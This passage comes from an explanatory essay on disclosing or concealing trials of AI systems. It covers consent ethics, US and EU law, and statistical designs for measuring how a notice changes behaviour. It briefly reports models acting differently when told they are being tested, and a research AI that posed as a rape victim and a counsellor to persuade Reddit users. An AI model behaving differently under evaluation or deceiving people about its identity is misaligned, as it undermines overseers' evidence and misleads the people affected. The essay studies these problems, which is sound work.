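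A developer can give a model the same messages with and without a notice of the trial, whereas a patient cannot go through the same consultation both ways. If the system has no memory, the first run does not affect the second. Fan and colleagues sent the same harmful requests with and without a full notice of the test.

The difference between the runs with and without the notice shows only the notice's effect. The run without it may still look like a test to the model, so the model's behaviour there is not necessarily a good estimate of its ordinary behaviour. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the developer has to repeat each case several times.

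People also react in different ways and get used to being watched. Copies of the same model share the same weights, so a cue in every trial session may push most of them in the same direction. A model without memory cannot get used to the cue, so a notice in the system prompt may affect the thousandth session as much as the first. Running the trial longer would not reduce the effect, but removing the notice from the model's input might, and users could still receive their own notice.

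As with users, the model should be as likely to think it is being tested during a trial as it is in ordinary use. That likelihood is not always zero. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models describe themselves as being in a simulation even in ordinary deployment.

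## What people in a trial are owed, and what the law allows to be withheld

A developer can leave a trial notice out of a model's input without depriving users of anything. Not telling users about the trial is different, because they may bear its risks and might have refused to take part. Better evidence can sometimes justify keeping the trial secret from them, but only if several conditions are all met.

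### The argument for secrecy

The case for running a trial in secret rests on four premises:

1. People need the evidence to prevent serious harm.
2. Disclosing the trial would distort the evidence enough to change a decision.
3. No design that discloses the trial would answer the question well enough.
4. The wrong done to the uninformed people, and the risk to them, are small enough.

This argument has force because openness can also hurt people who never agreed to anything. In the earlier example, an open trial let a company launch a version more dangerous than the company's own limit allowed. But the argument fails if even one premise is false. If an open trial would produce good enough evidence, for example, the importance of that evidence is only a reason to run the open trial.

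The Zurich researchers who tested AI persuasion on Reddit told the forum's moderators that a study of this kind was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to Retraction Watch. But no launch, law or safeguard depended on the result, so it is hard to say what harm it would have prevented.

TikTok's evidence could have had a more direct use in showing whether a safeguard against clusters of sad videos works, and whether it cuts people off from others who share their problem. Even the senators who called the experiment "depraved" accepted in their U.S. Senate letter that testing for effectiveness is common practice. They objected to the company's apparent fixation on engagement. A defender could reply that a company is more likely to keep a safeguard if it knows how the safeguard affects engagement. That may be true, but then the evidence is needed only because the company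 might drop a protection that works.

Disclosure may not have changed the conclusion of the Reddit trial. A notice would have had to cut the AI's success to less than a fifth to bring it down to the level of human commenters. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing a chatbot's purpose and instructions only halved its influence. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different measures and a label would also have stopped the AI from posing as a person. TikTok's engagement figures are not safety evidence, even if a notice would have spoiled them.

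The Zurich researchers also had alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on users. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) came closer to real deception in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They recruited 1,035 people to ask a chatbot for everyday advice, and gave some versions of the chatbot a hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on it. They measured people's beliefs before and after the conversation. Participants knew they were in a study, but the researchers explained the hidden aims only afterwards.

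The Zurich team could fairly reply that recruited volunteers are not forum users, and that old posts cannot show how users would respond to AI comments. Those limits might have been a good reason to ask the moderators for an exception to the ban on such comments, but they do not explain why the researchers never asked.

The two sides disagree most about the risk. The University of Zurich called the risks, including trauma, minimal, and the researchers had read every comment before posting it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and said it had caused harm. The AI had posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Researchers who check comments can remove abusive wording, but they cannot predict how a survivor of abuse will respond to advice from an invented counsellor.

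TikTok has a weaker case that its experiment was low-risk. The control group included minors, and the senators wrote that Congress had confronted the company in October 2021 with reports of children being drawn into videos about extreme dieting. The best defence is that the control group kept the algorithm they already had, so the experiment left them no worse off, but the same defence would excuse a company that never repaired a dangerous fault.

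### What disclosure protects

Someone who knows about a trial can act on their own judgement. They might check an experimental chatbot's medical advice, keep a private problem to themselves, or decide the risk is worth taking. A statistician may correctly call these reactions bias, but some of them also protect people. A secret trial gets more natural data partly by preventing people from protecting themselves in these ways.

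Fairness matters too, because TikTok's control group bore the risk while the company and later users stood to gain from the results. Choosing people at random is fairer than choosing those least able to complain, but it does not mean they agreed to take part. A supporter of secret trials can also appeal to fairness, since people who refuse every trial still benefit from evidence that others provide. Perhaps everyone has some duty to help with low-risk research, but that duty would not entitle a company to decide for people which risks they should take.

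Researchers are poorly placed to judge whether their own secrecy is necessary, because they benefit from the result. According to the Reddit moderators, the Zurich team switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee that had reviewed its earlier plan. The university said the committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the forum's rules.

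A reviewer with the power to refuse would be a better safeguard, but an imperfect one. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* that many ethics boards lack the technical knowledge to assess certain online studies, and can be too cautious or not critical enough.

### Observing, deceiving and withholding

A company that studies logs of ordinary use does not change what happens to its users. The main concern is privacy, which the company can better protect by removing names and limiting who reads the conversations. Sen and colleagues argue that using a platform is not the same as agreeing to research, and that people's expectations depend on the setting. People who post on a public forum expect strangers to read their posts, but they may not expect strangers to read what they confide to a chatbot.

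Deception wrongs people in a further way, because the researcher gives them a false belief and then uses it. Saying nothing can also deceive people, if they have good reason to assume something that isn't true. Users of r/ChangeMyView could rely on a rule against AI comments, so an unlabelled AI comment misled them even when it made no claim about its author. A chatbot company misleads people much less when it tests a slightly different version without announcing it, since users know that software changes.

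Withholding a known protection can be wrong even without deception. TikTok could have told every teenager in the control group that the safeguard was off, and some of them would still have seen thousands of harmful videos. Doctors usually consider a randomised trial acceptable only while experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. By that standard, a company may withhold an unproven safeguard, but its justification weakens as evidence accumulates that the safeguard works. The same applies to a silent trial in a hospital. Hiding the output of an unproven cancer detector protects patients from its mistakes, but once researchers know that it finds cancers doctors miss, hiding the output puts patients at risk.

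If TikTok gave children a safety control that did nothing, as New York alleges, it committed two of these wrongs by misleading them and withholding the protection they had asked for.

### Whether deception spoils later studies

Secrecy can also damage later research. Many economists refuse to deceive people in experiments because they fear that participants will distrust the next study. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested this in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*. Students played a trust game, and some learned that their supposed human partner had been a computer. When the researchers later invited the students to another experiment, the deception affected both who came back (selection) and how they behaved (reactivity).

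Later studies are more reassuring. *Much Ado About Deception* (Barrera and Simpson, 2012) reports two experiments, one on people who had been deceived and one on people who had only been exposed to deception indirectly. Neither suggested that deception made later results less valid. *The Importance of Being Honest?* (Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch, 2020) also concludes that deception may not spoil a pool of research participants.

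All of these people knew that they were taking part in research, and the deceptions were mild. Reddit users had not agreed to any study, and they learned about it from an angry public announcement. Their distrust may therefore be stronger, but no one appears to have measured how they behaved in later studies. Suppose 5% of a forum's users suspect a hidden trial before such an announcement and 30% suspect one afterwards. The next secret trial would then be partly open, and the researchers would not know which users were suspicious.

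In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system to see whether its maintainers would notice. Sen and colleagues report that the researchers hadn't first informed the maintainers or obtained proper approval, and that the case led to demands for stricter ethics rules. Maintainers who expect another test may inspect the next contribution more carefully, which could improve security but would make it harder to measure how careful they normally are.

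### Objections to experiments as such

Some people object to a trial even when they accept each of the options it compares. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found this in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. The director could print it on their badges, hang it on posters, or randomly assign patients to one or the other and see which saves more lives. People often rated the random comparison as less appropriate than choosing badges or posters for everybody.

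Supporters of disclosure face a difficulty, because a company that expects anger when it announces a test may hide the test or launch the new version untested. An untested launch exposes more people, and the company learns less from it, but it may attract fewer complaints.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) argued in *Critical Condition* that people do not dislike a company's experiment more than its worst option. Suppose half of the public dislikes badges and the other half dislikes posters. Each policy gets a middling average rating, but everyone dislikes part of an experiment that compares the two, so the experiment can get a lower average rating than either policy. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) replied with studies in which the same person rated both policies and the experiment. Many people still rated the experiment below the policy they liked least, so the explanation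 in *Critical Condition* cannot account for all objections to experiments.

Some of those objections may still be reasonable. A person can accept that a hospital director chooses a policy for patients and still think that using patients to gain knowledge requires their permission. The findings also do little to excuse TikTok, because they concern experiments in which people accept both options. Many people would reject leaving a known safeguard switched off for children, with or without an experiment.

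### Between full disclosure and secrecy

Researchers can ask people to agree to be misled. In *authorised deception*, participants learn beforehand that the researchers will hide or misdescribe something, but not what. A chatbot user might agree to talk to several versions over a year, knowing that one of them may try to flatter or persuade. Martin and Katz (2010) tested this with a placebo for laboratory pain, and the placebo worked about as well among people who had been warned as among those who had not. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single laboratory experiment, and people who refuse to be deceived will still be missing from the sample.

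Debriefing explains the deception afterwards and can let people withdraw their data, but it does not always undo the deception's effect. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave people false scores on a test of telling real suicide notes from invented ones. Even after learning that the scores were false, people given high scores rated their ability higher than people given low scores did. Explaining how false impressions persist reduced this problem. A company that has secretly tested a flattering chatbot may therefore need to do more than tell users that it flattered them.

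Letting people withdraw their data respects their choices, but it can reintroduce selection bias. Suppose a chatbot misled 50 of 1,000 users in a secret trial. After the debriefing, half of the misled users and a tenth of the others withdraw their data. Of the 880 users who remain, 25 were misled, or 2.8% instead of 5%. If the researchers are still allowed to count the 120 withdrawals, they can at least report that the true rate is between 2.5% and 14.5%.

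Where individual consent is impractical, researchers can consult the community. On Reddit, the researchers could have asked the moderators or all users. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's article connects this idea to the philosopher Sissela Bok, who discussed how a public can consent to a type of secret, such as war plans, without learning each one. The forum might well have refused, but expecting a refusal is a reason to change the study rather than avoid asking.

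A forum's moderators can speak for its rules but not for every user's willingness to take risks, and nobody has a
comparable role for the pedestrians around a self-driving car. Sen and colleagues do not treat consulting a community as a substitute for individual consent. They suggest clear public notice and an easy way to opt out where researchers cannot ask each person.

Their wider proposal covers what they call *social challenge studies*, which deliberately expose people or communities to a risk such as misinformation or hidden bots. They compare these with medical challenge studies, in which researchers infect healthy volunteers under controlled conditions. If researchers cannot protect or inform people during a study, Sen and colleagues would require them to:

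- justify the deception to an oversight board;
- show that no less harmful method exists;
- limit how often, how widely and how intensely people are exposed;
- debrief people where possible and let them withdraw their data;
- get approval from the platform or its moderators if individual consent is impossible;
- report openly how they ran the study and what its limits were.

The Zurich trial would have failed at least the requirement for moderator approval. The list is also useful because it covers the size of the exposure, which researchers can often reduce easily. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan (2023) in which survey questions about conspiracy theories increased belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions offered an alternative explanation.

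But the list doesn't require a team to show that disclosure would distort the result enough to matter. A team could meet all six requirements and still deceive people to remove a bias that would never have changed a decision. The medical comparison also does little to justify deception, because volunteers in infection studies know what they are agreeing to.

The position is different for people who attack a system. Security researchers set up "honeypots", fake targets that record what intruders do, and asking intruders for consent would ruin the study. Sen and colleagues think going without consent can be justifiable here if the risks are minimal, the research does not significantly violate anyone's rights, and the public interest is substantial. An AI company that watches for misuse could make a similar case, as long as its monitoring does not also expose everyone else's private conversations.

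### Consent rules in the United States

US research on people mostly follows the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations that normally requires informed consent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) (section 46.116 of title 45) lets an ethics board waive consent, or leave out parts of it, if five conditions hold:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
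- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information or biological samples, they could not practicably use a version that does not identify people;
- the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
- where appropriate, the researchers will give people more information afterwards.

A revision of the rule that took effect in 2018 and 2019 added the condition about identifiable information, so older descriptions, including the one in Sen and colleagues' paper, list only four conditions.

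Whether a board can waive consent depends largely on how it interprets the word "practicably". SACHRP, a committee that advises the US government on research ethics, said in 2013 that boards struggle to decide whether and how to apply the waiver criteria. In 2008 it had suggested that consent may be impracticable if requiring it would compromise scientific validity, for example because losing people who do not consent would bias the sample, or because learning the study's purpose would bias participants. American boards can therefore consider both consent selection and reactivity. But the minimal-risk condition still applies, so a board should not approve a secret trial that puts people in serious danger just because openness would spoil the data.

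The Common Rule also recognises a form of authorised deception. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) exempts some brief, harmless behavioural studies of adults from most of the rule's requirements. A study that deceives people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they have agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled.

Many company trials fall outside all of this. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company-funded A/B test to choose between two chatbots usually meets neither condition. Working with a university does not always change that. In 2014 Facebook published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether emotions spread. Two researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell decided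 that its ethics board did not need to review it, because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results.

Medical products are an exception because the FDA has its own consent rules for clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who funds the research. In December 2023 it issued a rule allowing review boards to waive consent for minimal-risk investigations under criteria that match the Common Rule's. A company testing a diagnostic AI that counts as a medical device may therefore need consent or a waiver. It may need neither to test a chatbot that people also ask about their symptoms.

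Laws against deceptive business practices still apply to companies that the research rules don't cover, and Congress is considering further duties. On 5 August 2026 a Senate committee advanced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental-health harms to minors. According to Carville, the House passed a related bill in June after removing that duty over concerns about free speech. Senator Blackburn said the duty would help prevent experiments like TikTok's. It could do so even if a company disclosed the experiment, because the duty concerns the harm to children.

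### Real-world testing in the European Union

European law is more specific about high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text. Article 60 covers tests in real-world conditions before a system goes on the market. The provider must submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to another six. The provider must report serious incidents.

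Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent, and those who later withdraw can ask the provider to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. These rules protect participants better than most company trials do, but they also mean that participants know about the test and people who object are missing from it, the two problems that secrecy is meant to avoid. The Act has no general exception for providers who fear that consent will distort their results.

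The law does have an exception for law enforcement. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test and its outcome must not have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's personal data afterwards. The first condition is stricter than the argument for secrecy set out above, because it is not met if asking for consent would only distort the result. An arrest based on the system's output would also be hard to reconcile with the ban on negative effects. A police force relying on the exception would probably have to run something like a silent trial, which could not measure how officers use the alerts.

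The public may not learn of such a test from the official register either. Providers must register most real-world tests in an EU database, but tests for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) amended the AI Act to allow real-world testing of more products. Article 60 had covered only certain uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. It now also covers high-risk AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. The extension has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main duties for high-risk systems will start to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028.

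A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft and some other products under national frameworks. These frameworks must include the consent requirement, but they need not include the usual requirement that people can reverse or disregard the AI's decisions, which would make little sense for a decision like braking that can't be undone. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, so it is unclear whether testing a car on a public road requires consent from a cyclist who passes it.

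### What Europeans must be told about everyday AI

Most chatbot trials involve products that are already on the market and not high-risk. For these, the important rule is Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are interacting with an AI, unless that is obvious. The rule exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

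Article 50 does not require a company to reveal that a trial is under way, what the trial measures or which version each person has. A company could therefore repeat OpenAI's unannounced test of GPT-4o without breaching it. Judging by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence, the label that Article 50 does require would change little in such a trial. A law requiring companies to disclose a persuasive chatbot's purpose would protect people better, and it need not distort a trial if companies kept the disclosure after launch.

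The Reddit trial is a harder case. The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a university that repeated the trial in the EU might claim that it did not have to label its comments. But in its draft guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission said that the transparency duties apply if researchers also use a system's output outside the research context, according to a summary on Mondaq. The European Commission (2026) issued its final guidelines in July. Comments on a public forum reach people who think they are having an ordinary discussion, so relying on the exemption would be legally risky. A separate exclusion for testing before launch would not help, because it does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

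Data-protection law also imposes a duty to inform people. Under Article 14 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, researchers who get personal data from a source other than the person concerned can skip individual notice if it would seriously impair the research, but they must still protect people's interests, including by making the information public. This exception does not cover data that people provide directly, such as what they type into a chatbot. The company must tell them why it is collecting that data, though a general statement that it uses conversations to test its models may be enough.

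## Designs that measure reactivity or correct for it

A developer who must disclose a trial can still choose whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Researchers can measure how much disclosure changes the results by randomizing these choices. If they can't randomize, they can try to weaken people's reaction to disclosure, or calculate how large that reaction would have to be to change a decision.

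### Crossing the version with the notice

The most direct design randomly assigns each user twice: to the old or the new version, and to receive a specific notice or not. Researchers then count incidents in the same way in all four groups. Suppose they find these rates per 10,000 sessions:

| | Old version | New version | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specific notice | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Specific notice | 50 | 25 | −25 |
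| Effect of notice | −10 | −15 | −5 |

The −5 in the corner is the interaction, which equals the bias derived earlier for the comparison between versions. A company that notified everybody would see only the rates of 50 and 25. It would underestimate the new version's rate by 15 and overstate its advantage over the old one by 5.

The design's main weakness is that it needs many sessions. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, the variance of a single session's outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). To find the number of sessions needed per group, researchers add the variances of the groups they are comparing, divide by the square of the effect they want to detect, and multiply by a constant. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84 if they test at the 5% significance level and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size (80% power).

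For the effect of notice on the new version, this gives

7.84 × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.0025 × 0.9975) / 0.0015² ≈ 22,600 sessions per group.

The interaction involves all four groups:

7.84 × (0.006 × 0.994 + 0.004 × 0.996 + 0.005 × 0.995 + 0.0025 × 0.9975) / 0.0005² ≈ 546,000 sessions per group.

The four groups together would require nearly 2.2 million sessions. Detecting the interaction takes about 24 times as many sessions per group as detecting the notice effect. The interaction is a third as large, which multiplies the requirement by nine, and its estimate includes the random error of four groups instead of two, which multiplies it by another 2.7. If the company stopped at 22,600 sessions per group, it would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the interaction, so a non-significant result would be almost no evidence of separability.

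These figures hold only if sessions are independent, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. The company also has to assign the notice by user, because someone who has read it will still know about the trial in the next chat. If each user has ten sessions with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the company needs 45% more sessions.

Studying a harm ten times rarer takes about ten times as many sessions, so researchers often study a proxy, a more common event that they expect to lead to the harm. Suppose the proxy is accepting a wrong answer, and it happens in 60, 40, 50 and 25 of every 100 sessions instead of every 10,000. Detecting the interaction then takes only about 2,900 sessions per group. But notice can change a proxy much more than it changes the harm, just as auditors changed hand cleaning far more than inspections changed death rates. One expert interviewed by Paskov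 and colleagues suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers before the study starts how good a proxy is, when nobody knows which answer would suit them.

Leaving some groups without specific notice is easier to defend if the company gives everyone a general notice that it tests new versions and studies the results. Users then know that they may be in a trial and can leave. However, the design measures only what the specific notice adds, because every group has received the general notice. This limitation doesn't matter if the general notice will stay in place after the trial, because it is then part of the target condition.

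*Can Humans Detect AI?* has the same gap, since all its writers knew they were in a study. It did include an easy check that other trials could copy, which was to ask people at the end what they thought the study was about. Researchers should be careful about dropping everyone who guesses correctly, though, because if the notice helps people guess, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment that used half of this design, randomly varying whether a human-resources specialist could see how much workers relied on an AI's recommendations. When the specialist could see it, reliance fell by 14%, from 30.5% to about 26%. The workers also became less accurate, even when the specialist could see their accuracy too. The experiment measured the effect of visibility, but it would have needed a second version of the AI to measure the interaction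 between visibility and AI version.

### Announcing the trial at different times

Nurses on the same ward talk to each other, so a hospital can't easily tell half of them about a trial and keep it from the rest. It can instead tell whole wards or sites at different times. Each ward or site starts counting incidents before anyone hears about the trial, and the researchers randomize the order of the announcements. They then compare the change in incident counts where staff have been told with the change over the same weeks where staff have not.

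Suppose incidents fall from 40 to 28 per 10,000 sessions at sites where staff have been told about the trial, and from 40 to 37 at sites still waiting to be told. The announcement then accounts for 9 of the 12 fewer incidents at the informed sites, assuming that incidents would otherwise have changed equally at both sets of sites and that staff at the waiting sites have not heard the news from a colleague. Without the waiting sites for comparison, researchers could attribute the whole fall to staff knowing about the trial, which is the mistake people made about the Hawthorne plant.

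The AI system's version has to stay the same around each announcement, or the researchers will confuse the effect of the notice with the effect of an update. To estimate whether the notice's effect depends on the version, they also need some sites on the old version and others on the new one. With only six or eight sites, one unusual hospital can determine the result.

Hnilo's soil-testing experiment used a related design. Farmers learned who would get the test, and the results arrived weeks later. A change during those weeks could have meant that farmers were preparing for the test. Hnilo therefore used the same timetable in villages where a lottery assigned the tests and villages where a computer did, so that any difference between them before the results arrived had to come from the method of assignment. Villages that never heard of the test provided a separate benchmark for the control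 farmers. Compared with that benchmark, control farmers in the lottery villages had changed how they farmed before any results arrived, while those in the computer villages had not. A company could get a similar benchmark by leaving a few sites out of the trial altogether.

### The effect of asking questions

Some trials begin with a questionnaire, which can change behaviour by itself. Researchers can estimate this effect with the Solomon four-group design. They randomly assign people to the treatment or control group, randomly choose who in each group answers the first questionnaire, and measure everyone at the end. They can also estimate whether the questionnaire's effect differs between the treatment and control groups. *In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) argues that trials of behavioural treatments cannot safely assume that this effect is the same in both.

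A Norwegian trial shows how much this could matter. Researchers trained secondary-school students to teach their peers about sex, and six months later asked those who had had sex before the study whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex.

| | First questionnaire | No first questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 43% |
| No training | 51% | 52% |
| Difference, in percentage points | +19 | −9 |

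In a conventional trial, everyone would have been given the questionnaire and the researchers would have concluded that the training worked. Among students who had not filled it in, the training appeared to do nothing or even some harm. The researchers thought the questionnaire had made students more receptive to the training by prompting them to reflect on their own behaviour. But only 403 students provided these data. The interaction calculated from the raw counts is 28 points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 49), without adjusting for students being in the same classes. After 12 months the differences were smaller and no longer significant.

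The effect can also go the other way. In a trial among Cherokee women, health education raised attendance at cervical screening by 6 points among those interviewed first and by 13 points among the others, though the reported test found no significant interaction. Both trials are covered in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011), a review of ten Solomon studies. The review found inconsistent evidence that assessments change behaviour, little evidence of interactions, and too few good studies to settle the matter.

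Small groups are still common. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health*, a recent trial of an exercise app, had 25 to 29 students in each of its four groups. A trial with groups of that size can reliably detect an interaction only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is far larger than most of the observation effects described so far.

*Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) recommends the Solomon design only when several features of a trial suggest that measurement will cause serious bias. One such feature is a measure that resembles the treatment. Suppose a new safeguard reminds users to check a chatbot's answers, and the researchers ask everyone each day whether they have spotted a mistake. The daily question gives the control group much the same reminder, so the safeguard will look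 less useful than it is. The researchers could avoid this by getting data on mistakes from the logs, or by asking only a random subset of users.

A Solomon design measures the effect of the pretest questions. Because everyone in it may know about the trial, a company can't use it to measure the effect of the notice disclosing the trial.

### Signalling opposite wishes

People may also change their answers to please the researchers. To find out how much this could distort a result, researchers can tell one random group that they expect more of some behaviour and tell another that they expect less. If these messages are stronger than any hints the study already gives, the behaviour of people who aren't trying to please the researchers should lie between the two groups' results.

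de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, tried this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money or choosing how much to invest. The weak message said, for example, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more". The strong message told people that they would do the researchers a favour by investing more. Other participants received the same messages with "less" in place of "more".

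| Message | Average gap between "more" and "less" | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.13 standard deviations | About 0 to 0.29 |
| Strong | 0.60 standard deviations | 0.23 to 1.06 |

In most tasks, the gap with the weak message was not statistically significant. The results with the strong message show that people will change their behaviour a good deal when researchers ask them to, but few trials include such a blunt request.

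The method also gives limits for a comparison. Suppose a company counts how many answers users flag as bad per 1,000 conversations. It tells some users that it expects them to flag more answers than usual, and others that it expects them to flag fewer.

| | Expect fewer flags | Expect more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 34 | 40 |
| New version | 22 | 30 |

The lowest plausible difference is the new version's low figure minus the old version's high one, 22 − 40 = −18. The highest is 30 − 34 = −4. Users flag fewer of the new version's answers in both cases, so a wish to please the company can't explain the whole difference. de Quidt and colleagues calculated limits in the same way for an experiment on performance pay. The gap between the limits from the weak messages was about 11% of the estimated effect of pay, and even the limits from the strong messages excluded zero.

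To avoid lying, they wrote that they expected more investment from "participants who are shown these instructions", which was true because the instructions themselves encouraged it. If they had instead told one group that they expected a treatment to work and another that they expected it to fail, at least one of the statements would have been false.

The method assumes that people on average go along with the message instead of defying it. Only about 5% of people defied it when researchers tested them twice, according to the World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects*. The same article notes that the stakes were tiny (one game involved splitting a dollar) and that participants never met the researchers or expected to deal with them again. A nurse whose manager chose the AI has more at stake and will deal with that manager again, and someone trying to misuse a chatbot has good reason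 to defy the company.

The limits also cover only demand effects. A user who hides an embarrassing problem because staff might read about it will hide it whichever message she sees. A hospital also should not tell doctors that it expects more mistakes in order to test how they respond. The method suits ratings and flags, where pushing people in the wrong direction harms nobody.

### General notice with unannounced dates

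A company can tell all its users that it will run trials during the coming year, what kinds of change it may test and what it will record, and let them opt out. It then picks the dates at random, runs each trial without further notice and afterwards publishes what it did. The trials measure the incident rate among people who know that trials happen but not when one is under way. The company needs this rate if users will still know about the trials in ordinary use.

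The company has to assume that people can't tell when a trial is running. It can check this with users who stay on the old version throughout. Their chatbot doesn't change on the trial dates, so a change in their behaviour on those dates would suggest that news of the trial has spread. A trial of a noticeably different personality will be much harder to hide than a trial of a better filter.

This design is also good for finding new kinds of failure, because people have little reason to avoid risky topics on any particular day. If a failure happens once in 10,000 sessions, the company has a 95% chance of recording it at least once in 30,000 sessions. Someone still has to recognise it in the logs, so the company could also tell a separate group about the trial and ask them to report problems, as long as it keeps their reports out of the incident rate.

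Medicine already uses consent of this kind. *The PRO-RCC study* follows Dutch patients with kidney cancer, who can agree in advance to take part in future trials. Those who agree also accept that they will hear nothing more if a trial puts them in its control group. The arrangement leaves out people who refuse, so it does not remove consent selection. It also does not work where the law requires specific consent, as the EU's AI Act does for most real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market.

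### Asking for consent after the random draw

Patients who join an ordinary trial hear about a promising treatment they may not get. Disappointment can make those who don't get it drop out or report feeling worse. In 1979 the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed assigning patients to groups before asking for their consent. In the "single consent" version of his design, researchers find eligible people in existing records, randomly assign them, and contact only those who will be offered the new treatment. The control group gets its usual care and isn't told about the trial. In the "double consent" version, each group learns about its own treatment but not the alternative.

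Simon, Shortreed and DeBar (2021), in *Zelen design clinical trials*, explain that researchers must then count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who refuse the offer. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering the treatment, which health services often want to know. This effect will be smaller than the effect of using the treatment. If a new safeguard prevents 20 incidents per 10,000 sessions among people who accept it, and a quarter of people refuse, the trial will find a reduction of 15. Detecting this smaller effect takes about 78% more sessions than if everyone accepted.

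Outcomes should come from records that exist for everybody. For example, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* used health records to identify outpatients at increased risk and randomly assigned them to no contact, a care-management programme or online skills training. It then looked for suicide attempts in death records, medical records and insurance claims. A questionnaire would have missed people who had died and alerted the control group to the study.

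Refusals can bias a sample if researchers lose track of the people who refuse. *A 12-month structured exercise reduces epicardial adipose volume in a frequency-dependent manner* used the Zelen design with older adults in China. Of the 156 people in the random draw, 13 declined to continue and 25 more did not complete the final assessment. The researchers acknowledge that these losses may have biased the sample.

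A more basic problem with single consent in an AI trial is that people who accept the new system know about the trial, while the control group does not. Zelen's design prevents disappointment in the control group but does not remove the extra care that treated users take because they know. In the four-group example, the company would compare the new version with notice (25 incidents) to the old version without it (60) and find a reduction of 35, when the real reduction among unaware users is 20.

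Trials within cohorts reduce the ethical difficulty by asking for general consent earlier. *Offer of a menu of different nicotine substitute products*, a trial for smokers in a long-running Swiss study of people with HIV, sets out three consents. People agree to regular data collection when they join the cohort. Researchers also ask them for permission to randomly assign them in future trials. Later, only those assigned to the new treatment hear about it, and they can accept or refuse. *The Trial within Cohorts (TwiCs) study design in oncology* (Kessels, May and colleagues, 2023) describes a further step in which everyone in the cohort receives the results, for example in a yearly newsletter.

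*Recurrent disease detection after resection of pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that doctors helping to set up one such trial questioned whether it was acceptable not to tell control patients they were in it. Patients seem to mind less; Kessels and colleagues cite surveys in which cancer patients had no ethical objection to serving as controls without further notice.

General consent works best when participants give it some time before a trial begins. In a Dutch rectal cancer trial, patients joined the cohort after their diagnosis and were randomized right after joining. Researchers therefore already knew which trial was coming when they asked for general consent, and this could have influenced whom they recruited.

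A chatbot company could build a similar cohort of users who agree to random assignment and to the use of their logs. For a low-risk update, it would not need to ask the selected users again, since the update arrives automatically. Both groups would then be equally unaware of the particular trial, which avoids the bias in the Zelen design. A new tool that people have to switch on is different because the company would have to tell the selected users about it.

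### Letting the reaction fade

During a run-in period, people know about the trial and are being measured, but everyone still uses the old version. Once behaviour settles, the researchers randomly assign versions and begin the comparison. They should define "settled" in advance, for example as three weeks in which the incident rate changes by less than 5%. Otherwise they may end the run-in when the numbers happen to look good.

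If notice prevents 15 incidents per 10,000 sessions at first and this effect halves every week, it will prevent fewer than one per 10,000 after four weeks. In the outpatient study described earlier, a run-in of 15 consultations per doctor would have removed most of the reaction.

But a rate that has stopped changing may not have returned to its level before people knew about the trial. Some of the extra care may last as long as the trial, and researchers can detect that only by comparing the rate with one measured before the announcement. For the reasons given earlier, a run-in also does little to address repeated reminders, people who are waiting to misuse the system, or a model that receives the notice in its input.

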